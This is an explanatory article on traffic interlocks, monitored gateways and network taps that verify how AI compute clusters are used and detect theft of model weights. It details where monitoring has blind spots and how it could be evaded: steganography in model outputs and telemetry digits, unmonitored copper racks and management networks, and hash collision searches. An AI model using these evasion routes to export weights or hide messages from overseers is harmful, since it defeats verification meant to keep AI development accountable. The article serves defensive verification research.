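# Traffic interlocks for compute clusters: forcing all communication through a monitored gateway

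## What is a traffic interlock and what is it for?

A traffic interlock is a device or set of devices that all data entering or leaving a group of AI computers must pass through. It keeps a record of the data that nobody can later change without being detected, and in some designs it also cleans or limits the flow. An outside party can later use the record to check how the operator used the computers, without reading all of the data. Most designs date from 2025 and 2026 and exist as papers, simulations or small prototypes.

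A building might hold tens of thousands of AI chips that serve a chatbot. The chips may exchange a lot of data with each other, but only a few optical fibres connect the building to the outside, and each fibre has a box on it. When a customer's question comes in, the box computes a short fingerprint of it, sends the fingerprint to an inspector and passes the question on. It does the same with the answer on its way out. The operator keeps the question and the answer, while the inspector holds only the fingerprints. Months later, the inspector picks one of the fingerprinted exchanges at random and asks the operator to show that the declared model gives that answer to that question.

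### Clusters, packets and fingerprints

The chips in such a building are accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Operators wire them into tightly connected groups called pods, which usually hold a few hundred accelerators and in some designs thousands. Many pods make up a cluster. Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and requires the accelerators to exchange intermediate results constantly. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The model produces its answer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this text contains far less data than the traffic among the chips that produce it.

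Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south", and traffic between machines inside it "east-west". The box in the picture above sits on the north-south links, where there are few cables and comparatively little data.

Network traffic moves in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers needed for delivery, and a payload, which holds the content. Chatbot services use packets inefficiently because they usually send each token as soon as it is generated. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates the overhead at about 200 bytes per token. By the paper's figures, a link of 100 gigabits per second, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, carries millions of packets every second, so any device on it has to process them automatically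 and at full speed.

The simplest such device is a network tap, which copies the traffic, either passively by splitting the light in the fibre or actively by receiving each packet and sending it on again. An active device can also alter what it resends. An active warden, for example, rewrites and re-times packets to destroy any messages hidden in them.

The payload is normally encrypted between the customer and the data centre, most often with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. An eavesdropper can see where a packet is going but not what it contains. Many data centres remove this encryption at a gateway just inside the building, so an interlock has to sit behind the gateway to record readable text rather than ciphertext.

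The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length (256 bits, for example) that a hash function computes from any amount of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The hash is therefore a commitment, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes as a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that the owner can produce the data later and prove that it is the same. If a message is short or predictable, however, anyone can hash likely guesses, such as "yes" and "no", and see which one matches. To prevent this, cryptographers mix a random string into the data before hashing it.

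A commitment also can't be checked if the original data is gone. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator must therefore keep all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires, or for as long as the operator wants to be able to show compliance.

### Explaining every output

The literature calls the operator the prover, since it has to show that it used the cluster as declared, and calls the party that checks the declarations the verifier. From the hashes alone, the verifier can tell only that certain data crossed at a certain time. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) adds a step in which the verifier occasionally selects a recorded output at random, and the prover has to demonstrate that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. This is usually done by recomputation, which means running the declared model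 again on the recorded inputs and comparing the results, in a setting that keeps the text from the verifier.

If the prover secretly trains a forbidden model behind the interlock, it has to get the new weights out to use them elsewhere. But everything that crosses the interlock must be something a permitted computation would have produced anyway, so it contains no information about the forbidden model. The prover also can't use the forbidden model to serve customers from behind the interlock, because that model's answers would differ from those of the declared one.

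In practice, recomputation seldom predicts an output perfectly. Researchers call the part it fails to predict unexplained information and measure it in bits. If the recomputation leaves only one possible next token, that token cannot carry a hidden message. If it leaves two equally likely tokens, the prover can send one bit by choosing between them. In general, a token to which the recomputation assigns probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of unexplained information.

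The aim is to make the leak small compared with what the prover would want to export. The weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes. At 1,000 hidden bits per second, exporting 500 gigabytes would take about 127 years.

Information could leak through a covert channel or a side channel. A covert channel hides information in traffic that passes through the interlock, for instance in the choice of words or the gaps between packets. A side channel is a physical path around the interlock, such as radio or a power line. The argument from explained outputs applies only to covert channels and relies on guards, inspections and sensors to deal with side channels.

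This kind of interlock also restricts only the export of results. Cankaya and colleagues say that a tap on the north-south links does not directly prevent hidden workloads. The accelerators can still run a forbidden computation, and its results may be very small. At 1,000 bits per second, a set of weights would take too long to leak to be useful, but a kilobyte describing a better training method takes eight seconds, and the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one bit. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile, and they see the remaining danger in hidden computation whose results fit into a faint signal. The interlock is therefore much better suited to enforcing rules about who may possess or deploy which model than rules about what anyone may find out. To enforce the second kind of rule, the verifier needs other evidence of how busy the accelerators were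 and what they were running.

### Agreements between rivals, and stolen weights

The main purpose of a traffic interlock is to verify agreements between parties that do not trust each other, especially states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, because it could fall behind if it alone held back. In a science brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) judged the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party, and named computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for tools of this general kind, according to SiliconANGLE's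 *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

Harack and colleagues point out that in an agreement between states, each side may be both prover and verifier. This explains much of the designs' complexity. Naci Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, assumes the worst of both sides. It treats the prover as a government secretly colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules, and the verifier as a similar alliance that wants to use the inspection to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Sending the verifier a copy of the traffic would let it spy on the prover, so only hashes may leave the interlock.

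The second purpose also concerns theft. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has taken control of a company's inference servers and hides the model's weights, piece by piece, in ordinary answers to users. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking content is called steganography. Companies already use a cruder defence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits how much data can leave its servers, because weights are large and text is small. But in a summary of their work, Rinberg and colleagues note that inference servers now put out about a terabyte of tokens per day, and that a company cannot easily restrict the text it sells. Recomputing a sample of the answers instead reduces how much each answer can hide.

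The same check serves both purposes, but the parties differ. In the theft case, the company that owns the cluster is the verifier, and it is looking for a compromised server of its own. Nobody has to hide the text from the checker, which removes the most awkward part of the treaty version. Speed matters more, though, because the company wants to notice a leak before all the weights are gone, while a treaty inspector can still act on a violation found after three months.

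### The covert adversary

A verifier can't recompute everything, because that would take a second set of clusters about as large as the first. Whether recomputing a sample is enough to deter cheating depends on what a potential cheater fears.

Cryptographers used to work with two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest one follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious one may do anything at all. Protocols against semi-honest adversaries are fast but offer weak protection, while the stronger protocols needed against malicious ones are often too slow to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2007) introduced an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, which will cheat if it can do so undetected, but not if it is likely to be caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure does lasting damage. Under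 their definition, the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, called the deterrence factor. The paper's basic protocol achieves ε = 1/2, and a slower version achieves 9/10. They stress that an adversary who takes the risk may still cheat successfully without being caught.

The *System overview* turns this into a rule of thumb for treaties. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 96%, the penalty need only be slightly larger than the expected gain, but if the chance is 10%, it has to be more than ten times as large.

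Random sampling can reach the higher figure with a modest number of checks. If a fraction *f* of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of checking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks catch a prover who falsifies one record in a thousand with 96% probability, regardless of the total number of records. The formula assumes that a false record always fails its check.

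A single detection can be enough against a covert adversary, because one proven mismatch exposes the whole scheme. The adversary must therefore stay hidden every time, whereas an attacker who does not mind exposure can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Exporting a model through hidden bits takes a very large number of doctored outputs, and the prover would risk detection with each one.

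If the prover falsifies only one record in a million, the same formula gives 3,200 checks about a 0.3% chance of finding a falsified record. Sampling therefore deters bulk export but does very little to deter the rare short message.

A second weakness is that a failed check doesn't prove cheating. In Aumann and Lindell's definition, the protocol accuses only parties that cheated, but hardware can't guarantee this. The *System overview* notes that a check may fail because of an evasion attempt, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or faulty evaluation software, and that the mismatch alone doesn't show which. The prover has less to fear if it can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if the verifier treats every glitch as a breach. The draft proposes measuring the ordinary error rate before the system goes into use and agreeing in advance on how an investigation escalates.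 That seems right, but it makes the strength of the deterrent depend partly on diplomacy.

A covert adversary must also be one that exposure would harm. A state about to leave the agreement anyway no longer fits that description, and neither does a foreign thief beyond the reach of any court. Detecting the thief is useful mainly because the company can then cut the connection.

### From chips to cables

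The work behind the interlock began with monitoring on the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the prover, the verifier and the covert adversary to large training runs. In that plan, firmware on each accelerator occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash of it. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner has to account for each snapshot with a record of the training run that produced it. Shavit modeled the plan on nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and only monitoring can show which. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could police the largest runs worldwide, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. But the scheme needed security features that many chips already sold lacked.

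Researchers then turned to the network cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined, among many other options, how network equipment could enforce bandwidth limits that permit some kinds of work and hamper others. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues included network taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification, along with others such as power meters and whistleblower programmes. They valued taps because operators could add them to existing chips, but they had no solution for confirming from the captured data that a cluster ran only the claimed work. In the same month, Harack and colleagues described the "digital perimeter", a boundary that no data can cross without the verifier noticing. They estimated that focused work might produce devices outside the chip in as little as several months, compared with several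 years for new mechanisms inside it. They also warned that a perimeter alone is imperfect, because a prover may hide data in digits that look like noise.

The 2026 papers develop these sketches into specifications. Cankaya and colleagues call their version a Secure Gateway Device and describe it in detail, including how it treats individual header fields. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses the name "verifier interlock". The term "interlock" appeared earlier in the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, which covers secure processors that would sit beside each accelerator and lists an "accelerator interlock" among the design's components. This chip-level version remains an alternative to a separate device on the network cable.

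None of these works describes a tested system yet. Cankaya and colleagues write that their design still needs empirical validation, and the other 2026 paper sketches a plan for a prototype. The field is also small. Cankaya wrote the *System overview*, thanks Scher and Baker for comments on it, and co-wrote the gateway paper, so agreement among these works is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

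## Where must interlocks sit to catch all the traffic?

A network tap records only what passes along its own cable, so the choice of cables determines what the verifier can check later. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Naci Cankaya, 2026) compares the possible positions. Traffic to or from the outside world crosses every level of a data centre's network, from the individual server up to the cables that leave the building. Traffic between machines goes only as high as it must to connect them, so two accelerators in the same rack can exchange data that never leaves the rack. A tap on the internal network therefore catches only the traffic that reaches its level.

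### From the edge of the building to the inside of a rack

The outermost position is the edge, where the north-south links leave the building. Prompts, uploaded files, new training data and administrators' commands come in through these links, and answers, status reports and finished weights go out. The verifier can ignore the exchanges and relay servers this traffic may pass through beyond the building, because the tap sits before them. In theory, nacicankaya argues, a perfect record at the edge of a building without side channels would make every other tap unnecessary, since the prover's instructions to the accelerators and the results they return must cross the edge.

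An interlock at the building's edge misses work that begins and ends inside. If researchers query a model from a computer in the next room, or if one pod generates text that another pod trains on, no traffic crosses the edge at the time. A record made at the edge also doesn't show which accelerators produced a given answer.

A tap on each pod's front-end link fills both gaps. This link is the ordinary Ethernet connection between the pod and the rest of the data centre. It carries prompts, tokens, training scripts and the scheduler's instructions, so the tap shows what task the operator gave the pod and what came back. The tap does not capture the computation inside the pod or anything that leaves through the pod's other cables.

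Some of those cables lead to the storage network, which connects the accelerators to the disks. It carries datasets and model weights to the accelerators, and returns checkpoints, the copies of the weights that operators save during training. A tap here can reveal that a pod has loaded an undeclared model. But weights stay in memory once the pod has loaded them, so secret extra use of a declared model causes no storage traffic. Little or no storage traffic doesn't rule out training either, because a cluster can generate its own training data, as Baker and colleagues point out.

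The links between pods belong to the compute network, which joins accelerators to work on one problem together. In training, each copy of the model uses its share of the data to calculate gradients, which are corrections to its weights, and the copies combine their gradients before they take the next step. If the model is spread over several pods, these links also carry activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. A tap here can expose a secret training run that needs more than one pod, but it misses any run that fits inside one. The data is also hard to interpret because gradients and activations are tensors, large arrays of numbers, and the verifier can't tell what they were for without knowing which computation produced them.

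Taps inside a rack would miss the least traffic, but the accelerators there exchange activations at terabytes per second, often over proprietary connections, and their memory sits in the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues conclude that tapping individual chips would mean replacing or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Connections between servers use more open designs and carry closer to 100 gigabytes per second, though even one of them would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds. For most data centres, nacicankaya expects the lowest practical position to be between a pod's "leaf" switches, which attach to the servers, and the "spine" switches, which connect the leaf switches to each other. Baker and colleagues warn that taps this far from the chips may work better as a supplement to recomputation than as a guarantee on their own.

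### How much to enclose

Harack and colleagues considered recording the traffic between all communicating devices and judged it impractical. They suggest drawing a boundary around a pod or a whole data centre and recording only what crosses it. A smaller boundary gives the verifier more detail but requires more taps. The right size depends mostly on whether the accelerators inside are doing inference or training.

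Copies of a model that answer different customers don't need to communicate with each other, so inference sends much less traffic between servers than training does. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured this traffic on two servers with two accelerators each. Training a model with 8 billion parameters sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. The test was small, but they estimate a similar gap for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. If a training step takes ten seconds, each copy of that model must send and receive a total of about 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 accelerators serving the same model to users needs about 1.4 megabytes per second.

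An inference pod can therefore sit inside a sealed perimeter with one low-bandwidth, monitored link. nacicankaya calculated the load for a pod of 256 accelerators that produces 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, most of it formatting, the link would carry about 0.77 gigabits per second. If the same pod were wired for large training runs, its compute links to other pods would have a combined capacity of 204.8 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times that load. The 0.77-gigabit estimate covers only chatbot traffic, and the *System overview* lists the actual mix of traffic entering and leaving an AI data centre as an open question.

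Loading a model is the main task that needs more bandwidth than a thin link provides for normal use. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, it caused a short spike far above the normal inference traffic. But 500 gigabytes of weights take only about seven minutes to cross a 10-gigabit link, so the operator of a sealed pod can still change models. The transfer is also easy to check by comparing the file's hash with that of a declared model.

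Training breaks this arrangement because the pods have to share gradients. The *System overview* gives two options. One is to enlarge the perimeter, possibly to contain the whole training cluster, so that the gradients never cross it. The verifier then records little except the inputs at the start and the outputs at the end, perhaps months later. Explaining the final weights from that record would require repeating the entire run, unless the prover also committed to checkpoints along the way and the verifier re-ran randomly chosen stretches between them. The other option is to keep the smaller perimeters and tap the fast links between them. The draft leaves the prover and the verifier to negotiate which option to use.

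The two sizes can also be combined. Harack and colleagues describe nested perimeters, with one gateway at the edge of the building and another at each pod. A message from outside then leaves at least two records, and a prover who wants to hide it has to defeat two devices. The verifier can also compare the records. If a prompt reached a pod without entering at the edge, it must have come from inside the building.

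A perimeter also has to stay closed, but AI chips often fail, and a technician who opens a pod to replace one could add a cable or a transmitter. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector oversee such repairs, though they don't know how much this would slow operations. They also suggest keeping pods at least a few feet from other equipment to make it harder for signals to cross the gap.

One proposal is a movable perimeter for armed forces that want to hide where their computers are. Both sides would inspect one or more pods in a standard shipping container and seal the container, which the owner would then take to a secret location. The container would stay in contact with the verifier through a network that conceals its position. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

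### Sampling the fast links at random

No recorder could keep all the traffic between training pods. Tapping only some links wouldn't work, because the prover could send hidden traffic over the others. So nacicankaya proposes tapping every link but recording only one at a time.

A passive splitter on each fibre diverts a small share of the light, perhaps 5 or 10 percent, and lets the rest continue to its destination. In a pod with 256 such links, the diverted beams run to an optical switch, which directs one at random to a recorder and after a while changes to another. The splitters divert light whether or not the switch has selected their link, so the prover can't predict which transfers the recorder will capture. Since the splitters are passive, the verifier can't use them to insert anything into the prover's training run.

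The recorder might keep one ten-thousandth of the traffic, which still amounts to about 20 gigabits per second. The prover labels every transfer with its job, tensor type, model layer and training step. The verifier can then have the relevant part of the computation repeated from a declared checkpoint and compare the result with the sample. Without the labels, someone would have to search for the sample among all the intermediate results of the repeated run.

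One sample can reveal a lot, because a gradient depends on at least one whole batch of training data. A slice of the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing it from the start, can depend on tens of thousands of tokens. These tensors contain so many numbers that each tensor is practically unique to the computation that produced it. Storing only a hash may not be enough, because a repeated computation can round slightly differently, and the hashes would then not match. Since there are few samples, the recorder can store the tensors themselves.

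How well this deters cheating depends on how long the cheating lasts. Suppose the prover uses one of the 256 links for hidden traffic, and the switch picks one link at random to record in each interval. The chance of picking the hidden link is 1/256, or about 0.4%, in any one interval, but the chance of picking it at least once in 1,000 intervals is 1 − (255/256)^1000, or about 98%. This assumes that the recorder captures some of the hidden traffic each time the switch picks the link, and that the check recognises it as undeclared. The check would very likely catch a training run that exchanges gradients for weeks, but would probably miss a single short transfer.

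The sampler is still a proposal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean and Amodo Design, an engineering company, have built prototypes of physical network taps. Amodo is also studying whether passive splitters leave enough light for the fastest links to work reliably. According to the *System overview*, the answer will determine whether taps on the storage and compute networks can come into use quickly.

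### Copper racks and very large pods

Optical splitters work only on optical fibre. Within a rack, where distances are a few metres at most, manufacturers often use copper because it is cheaper. NVIDIA's NVL72, for example, connects 72 accelerators with copper. Nobody can passively split the signal in a copper cable at these speeds, so a copper connection needs an active tap.

nacicankaya sees two ways to build one. The manufacturer could modify the switch chip inside the rack so that it copies a sample of the traffic to a separate output. This would not delay the original traffic, but it requires a custom chip. Alternatively, the data centre could insert retimers, devices that clean up a signal and resend it, with an extra output for the verifier. Retimers add a delay at every hop, and standard ones don't have that output. Either approach needs a vendor's help and at least a year before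 manufacturing can begin. Trust is a further problem. If the verifier assumes, as the *System overview* does, that the prover's government colludes with its domestic companies, a switch from one of those companies is poor evidence.

This blind spot is growing. In April 2026, nacicankaya expected that a single rack of NVIDIA's planned NVL576 could do the main training of a model that was frontier at the time. He considers secret work inside such a rack arguably the worst case for the verifier. The prover would still need to get instructions in and results out past the front-end tap, and load any undeclared model past the storage tap.

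Google's pods cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. A pod can contain more than 9,000 of Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, which is enough to train a frontier model on its own. If the verifier taps only the links between pods, it could miss the whole training run. A random sample of the traffic between pods is therefore much stronger evidence about a cluster of many small pods than about one of a few very large pods. Google uses optical fibre inside the pod but sends light in both directions through the same fibre, which makes passive splitting especially difficult. Until someone finds a way around this, the verifier has to rely on the front-end and storage links.

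### Shared cables and management traffic

Some operators give the front-end, storage and compute networks their own switches and cables, while others run two of them, often front-end and storage, through the same equipment. On shared equipment, the operator can reroute traffic by changing software settings, so a tap may miss the traffic it was meant to catch. nacicankaya recommends at least one tap on every path that matters, and several along the same path to reveal unexpected routes. Physically separate networks are easier to monitor because an inspector can see where a cable goes, but has to trust the operator to label packet headers correctly. Replacing the switches could enforce this separation, but adding taps to the existing cables would disrupt the data centre less.

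Even a well-placed tap records traffic that is hard to explain. The *System overview* acknowledges that much of the traffic on a front-end link has nothing to do with training or inference. Administrators log in to servers remotely, copy files and install software, while the servers report temperatures, faults and the time. Nobody can recompute the last digits of a temperature reading from the recorded inputs, so the prover could replace them with a message. If 10,000 servers each sent one reading per second with four unpredictable bits, the readings could carry 40,000 hidden bits per second.

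Much of this traffic can be cut, since nobody outside the building needs every reading from every server. nacicankaya proposes sending summaries at fixed intervals, in a strict format and a fixed order. This removes most of the free digits but makes remote troubleshooting harder. Many data centres also have an "out-of-band" management network, which lets administrators restart a server when its normal connection fails. nacicankaya's diagram of tap positions omits this network, but a cable from it to the outside would bypass the front-end tap.

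### Training across several data centres

In a comment on the *System overview*, a reader asked whether the scheme would have to forbid training one model in several data centres at once. Such training would continuously send gradients out of the building, and the verifier couldn't be sure that they went only to another monitored site. The reader suggested monitoring every site in the run and requiring each hash that leaves one site to match a hash that arrives at another.

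Even when matching hashes prove that the data arrived, someone may have copied it on the way. A splitter on the cable between the sites would be enough to copy it, and anyone with the starting weights, the training settings and all the gradients can reconstruct the model. Harack and colleagues propose a partial solution called a "cryptographic boundary", in which a gateway at each site uses one key from the prover and one from the verifier to encrypt everything that leaves. A copy made on the way is then useless unless both parties agree to decrypt it. The encryption would add work on some of the busiest links in the system.

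Cankaya conceded in his reply that the traffic would be extremely heavy and the links hard to secure. He expects the coming generation of very large clusters to make training across sites unnecessary. If developers insisted on it, he would treat each site separately, require the prover to explain its traffic, and sample the links between sites at random. Harack and colleagues instead plan on the assumption that training across many sites will work with little loss of efficiency, so the rules have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

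Some evidence supports planning for that case. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change in its weights. Exchanging every 500 steps cut the traffic between their two servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and training still made progress. They haven't shown that the method works as well for a frontier model.

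The same hundredfold reduction in traffic would bring the estimate for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 down to about 2.6 gigabytes, or 21 gigabits, per second. A tap on an ordinary 100-gigabit link could then hash all the traffic, so the verifier wouldn't need random sampling. But each exchange would summarise 500 steps of training, and someone may have to repeat all of them to explain the data sent. A secret run would also have a hundred times less data to smuggle between sites. If methods like DiLoCo succeed at scale, the volume of traffic will matter less than the security of the cables and the amount of recomputation needed.

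### Clusters that nobody declared

Another reader objected that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. At a minimum, the reader wrote, the two sides need a system for tracking chips that they both trust. Cankaya agreed that this is an important problem that comes before his own, and said its solutions are more political than technical. An interlock can provide evidence only about traffic in and out of the declared clusters it is connected to.

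Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden clusters as a separate task. The verifier could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction and check at each stage who has them and where they are. Chips already sold are harder to trace, though inspectors might still find the owners and locations of many. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can help find large buildings that give off a lot of heat. A state could hide a data centre under water, but few companies know how to build one there, and their employees might talk. Inspectors would also check the plans of declared buildings during construction, since a hidden room could hold a second cluster.

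Training across several sites makes this task harder too, because a violator can split a hidden cluster into parts too small to notice from above. Baker and colleagues expect tracking and whistleblowers to remain useful in that case, but inspections to work less well. The interlock itself may add to the problem. A third reader of the *System overview* argued that if monitoring makes declared clusters slow and expensive to use, developers will move their serious work, legal or not, to unmonitored computers.

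Small errors in tracking could leave room for a large violation. In April 2026, nacicankaya wrote, citing the research group Epoch AI, that the world's stock of AI accelerators was equivalent to about 15 million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip. If 1% were missing from the records, that would be 150,000 chips, three-quarters as many as in xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

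## What does the interlock record when the traffic is encrypted?

An interlock records hashes whether or not the traffic is encrypted. Encryption changes what the hashes represent and what the prover has to keep to explain them later. In the simplest arrangement, the interlock sits behind the gateway that decrypts the traffic, so it hashes plaintext.

### One answer on its way out

Suppose the model answers a customer's question with 120 tokens. The server wraps each token in a short block of text that also contains the request's ID, the time and the model's name. It sends each block in an Ethernet frame, the unit in which most data-centre networks carry a packet. In the *System overview*, the tap receives these frames in a continuous stream, mixed with other customers' answers, administrators' logins and file transfers, and can't identify where the answer begins or ends. The tap hashes the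 payloads from a group of packets together and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fibre.

A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic, and if the results match the hashes the tap sent, it knows that the tap has sent only what it should. Both parties store the hashes. The prover also stores the original data, or whatever it needs to recreate that data exactly.

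The tap doesn't attach a time to the hash, because the last digits of a precise timestamp look random, and a rigged tap could use them to pass the prover's secrets to the verifier. Instead, the prover and verifier each record when the hash arrives, and Cankaya and colleagues expect those times to be practically the same. If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the verifier can still learn how busy the prover's link is by counting the hashes.

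### Why the hash leaves out the headers

A hash is useful later only if the prover can reproduce exactly the same bytes, and headers make this difficult. For security, networking software fills some header fields with random values, such as the number from which a connection starts counting its data. Operators rarely keep these values after delivery. If the hash covered the headers, a prover that had lost even one of these values could not reproduce the hash, even with a perfect copy of the answer.

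The prover could store the headers too, but nacicankaya estimates that this would roughly triple the storage. Most designs therefore hash only the payload. This leaves the headers unchecked, so the interlock has to overwrite any field that could hold a hidden message. Hashing only the payload also simplifies the device, since it can hash a packet before or after rewriting its header and get the same result.

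Separating payloads from headers takes very little extra work. In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, engineers sent test traffic through a server at up to 400 gigabits per second and hashed it with and without the headers. Removing the headers made little difference to speed, even for the shortest packets, and sometimes made hashing slightly faster because there was less to hash.

Payloads can also produce different hashes when the same file is sent twice, because an operating system doesn't always split the data into packets at the same places. The prover can store the stream exactly as it crossed the tap, or use special networking software that always splits data the same way. The *System overview* mentions a demonstration of such software, which its developers had not yet published. Amodo Design calls a reproducible definition of what to hash the most important open question in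 its work.

### How much traffic one hash covers

Cankaya and colleagues call the number of frames under one hash the hashing boundary. In their example, the boundary is 150 frames, and each frame carries one token. Two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The second hash covers the remaining 40 tokens and the next 110 frames.

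The prover keeps a manifest, a list of what each hash covers. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Cankaya and colleagues give entries equivalent to these:

| Hash | Answer | Tokens covered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1–120 |
| First | 2 | 1–30 |
| Second | 2 | 31–70 |

If the verifier picks the first hash, the prover looks it up and submits both prompts and both answers to the checking facility. The facility rebuilds the 150 frames and compares their hash with the recorded one.

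A short boundary means many hashes to store but little to recompute for each check. At the extreme, every frame has its own hash. A boundary as long as a month would need only one hash for all that traffic, which would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work. The *System overview* lists the best size as an open question.

Real traffic mixes answers together more than the example does. A cluster that produces 200 million tokens per second sends 150 frames in less than a microsecond, but any one answer gets a new token only every 10 to 100 milliseconds. So 150 consecutive frames would usually contain single tokens from 150 different answers. The manifest would need 150 entries for the hash of those frames, and the checking facility would have to process 150 conversations to explain 150 tokens. The tap could avoid this by grouping frames by connection, since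 the headers show which connection a frame belongs to.

A reader of Amodo Design's post suggested arranging the hashes in a tree, which would ease the trade-off between storage and recomputation. The device hashes each frame, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The verifier stores only this last hash. To prove that a particular frame was among a million, the prover supplies the frame and about 20 intermediate hashes, which are enough to recalculate the last one. The verifier can therefore store one hash covering a long period of traffic and still check a small part of that traffic.

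The manifest can also help the verifier choose what to check. Without it, the verifier has to request a run of hashes long enough to be likely to contain a complete file or answer, because the tap ignores the boundaries between them. The *System overview* suggests that the prover keep a private manifest with the detailed evidence and, if it wishes, publish another with general labels. The public manifest might label certain hashes as part of an answer and others as part of a file download.

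The verifier doesn't need to trust these labels, since the checking facility can confirm them. But the verifier should also sample hashes with uninteresting labels, because a prover could label traffic it wants to hide as a file download.

### Two ways to attack the hashes

A dishonest prover could cheat by finding two texts with the same hash, sending one out and later showing the inspector the other. Simple checksums, which networks use to catch accidental errors, offer no protection. Amodo Design demonstrated this with a made-up payment order, changing the amount from 1,000 to 9,000 and adjusting a few characters of padding to get the same checksum.

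Even a good hash function fails if its output is too short. With *N* possible hashes, two packets will first get the same hash by accident after about √(π*N*/2) packets on average. A 400-gigabit link full of the shortest packets carries about 595 million of them per second. With 64-bit hashes, the first match would come after about nine seconds. With 128-bit hashes, it would take more than 1,200 years, and Amodo Design concludes that hashes need at least 128 bits.

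That calculation covers only accidental matches. A prover who searches for a match can test candidates much faster than a network link can carry packets. Specialised Bitcoin chips calculate about 200 trillion hashes per second. At that speed, one chip would find two texts with the same 128-bit hash in about a day and a half. A 256-bit hash, which Cankaya and colleagues assume, makes such a search infeasible.

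A secret key would also stop the search, because without it the prover couldn't test any candidates. Amodo Design sees this as a possible advantage of keyed hash functions when the verifier controls the device. But a prover without the key couldn't recalculate the hashes to confirm that the tap was sending nothing else. In tests with ordinary 1,500-byte packets on a 32-core server, the keyed functions also kept up with the incoming traffic, while BLAKE3, which needs no key, did not. BLAKE3 works better on larger inputs, so hashing packets in groups would help.

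A dishonest verifier instead wants to find out what the prover's customers are reading. If each frame contains one token and the rest of the frame is predictable, there are only about 200,000 possible frames, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. The verifier can hash them all in advance and look up each hash as it arrives. The block around each token currently includes the time and a request ID, which make guessing harder, but operators might remove them to save space.

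Longer groups of tokens have many more possible sequences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a Bitcoin chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to cover every sequence of three tokens and about a third of the sequences of four. Using a thousand chips would add only about half a token to that length. But real text is easier to guess than random sequences. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, the chip could try every plausible sequence of about seven tokens. They therefore recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each block or hashing many frames together, which they say eliminates the problem at 100 frames per hash.

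Ten tokens may be too few to prevent guessing, because many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict and a verifier with a good language model would try the most likely continuations first. If each token held three bits of uncertainty on average, a month of guessing would cover about 23 tokens. Hashing 100 frames together is much safer, and customers would notice no difference because their tokens would still arrive one at a time. But grouping frames by connection would make short answers guessable again, since a reply such as "Yes, that is correct" would be hashed alone. Adding a secret random string to each group would protect these replies.

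### Readable text or ciphertext

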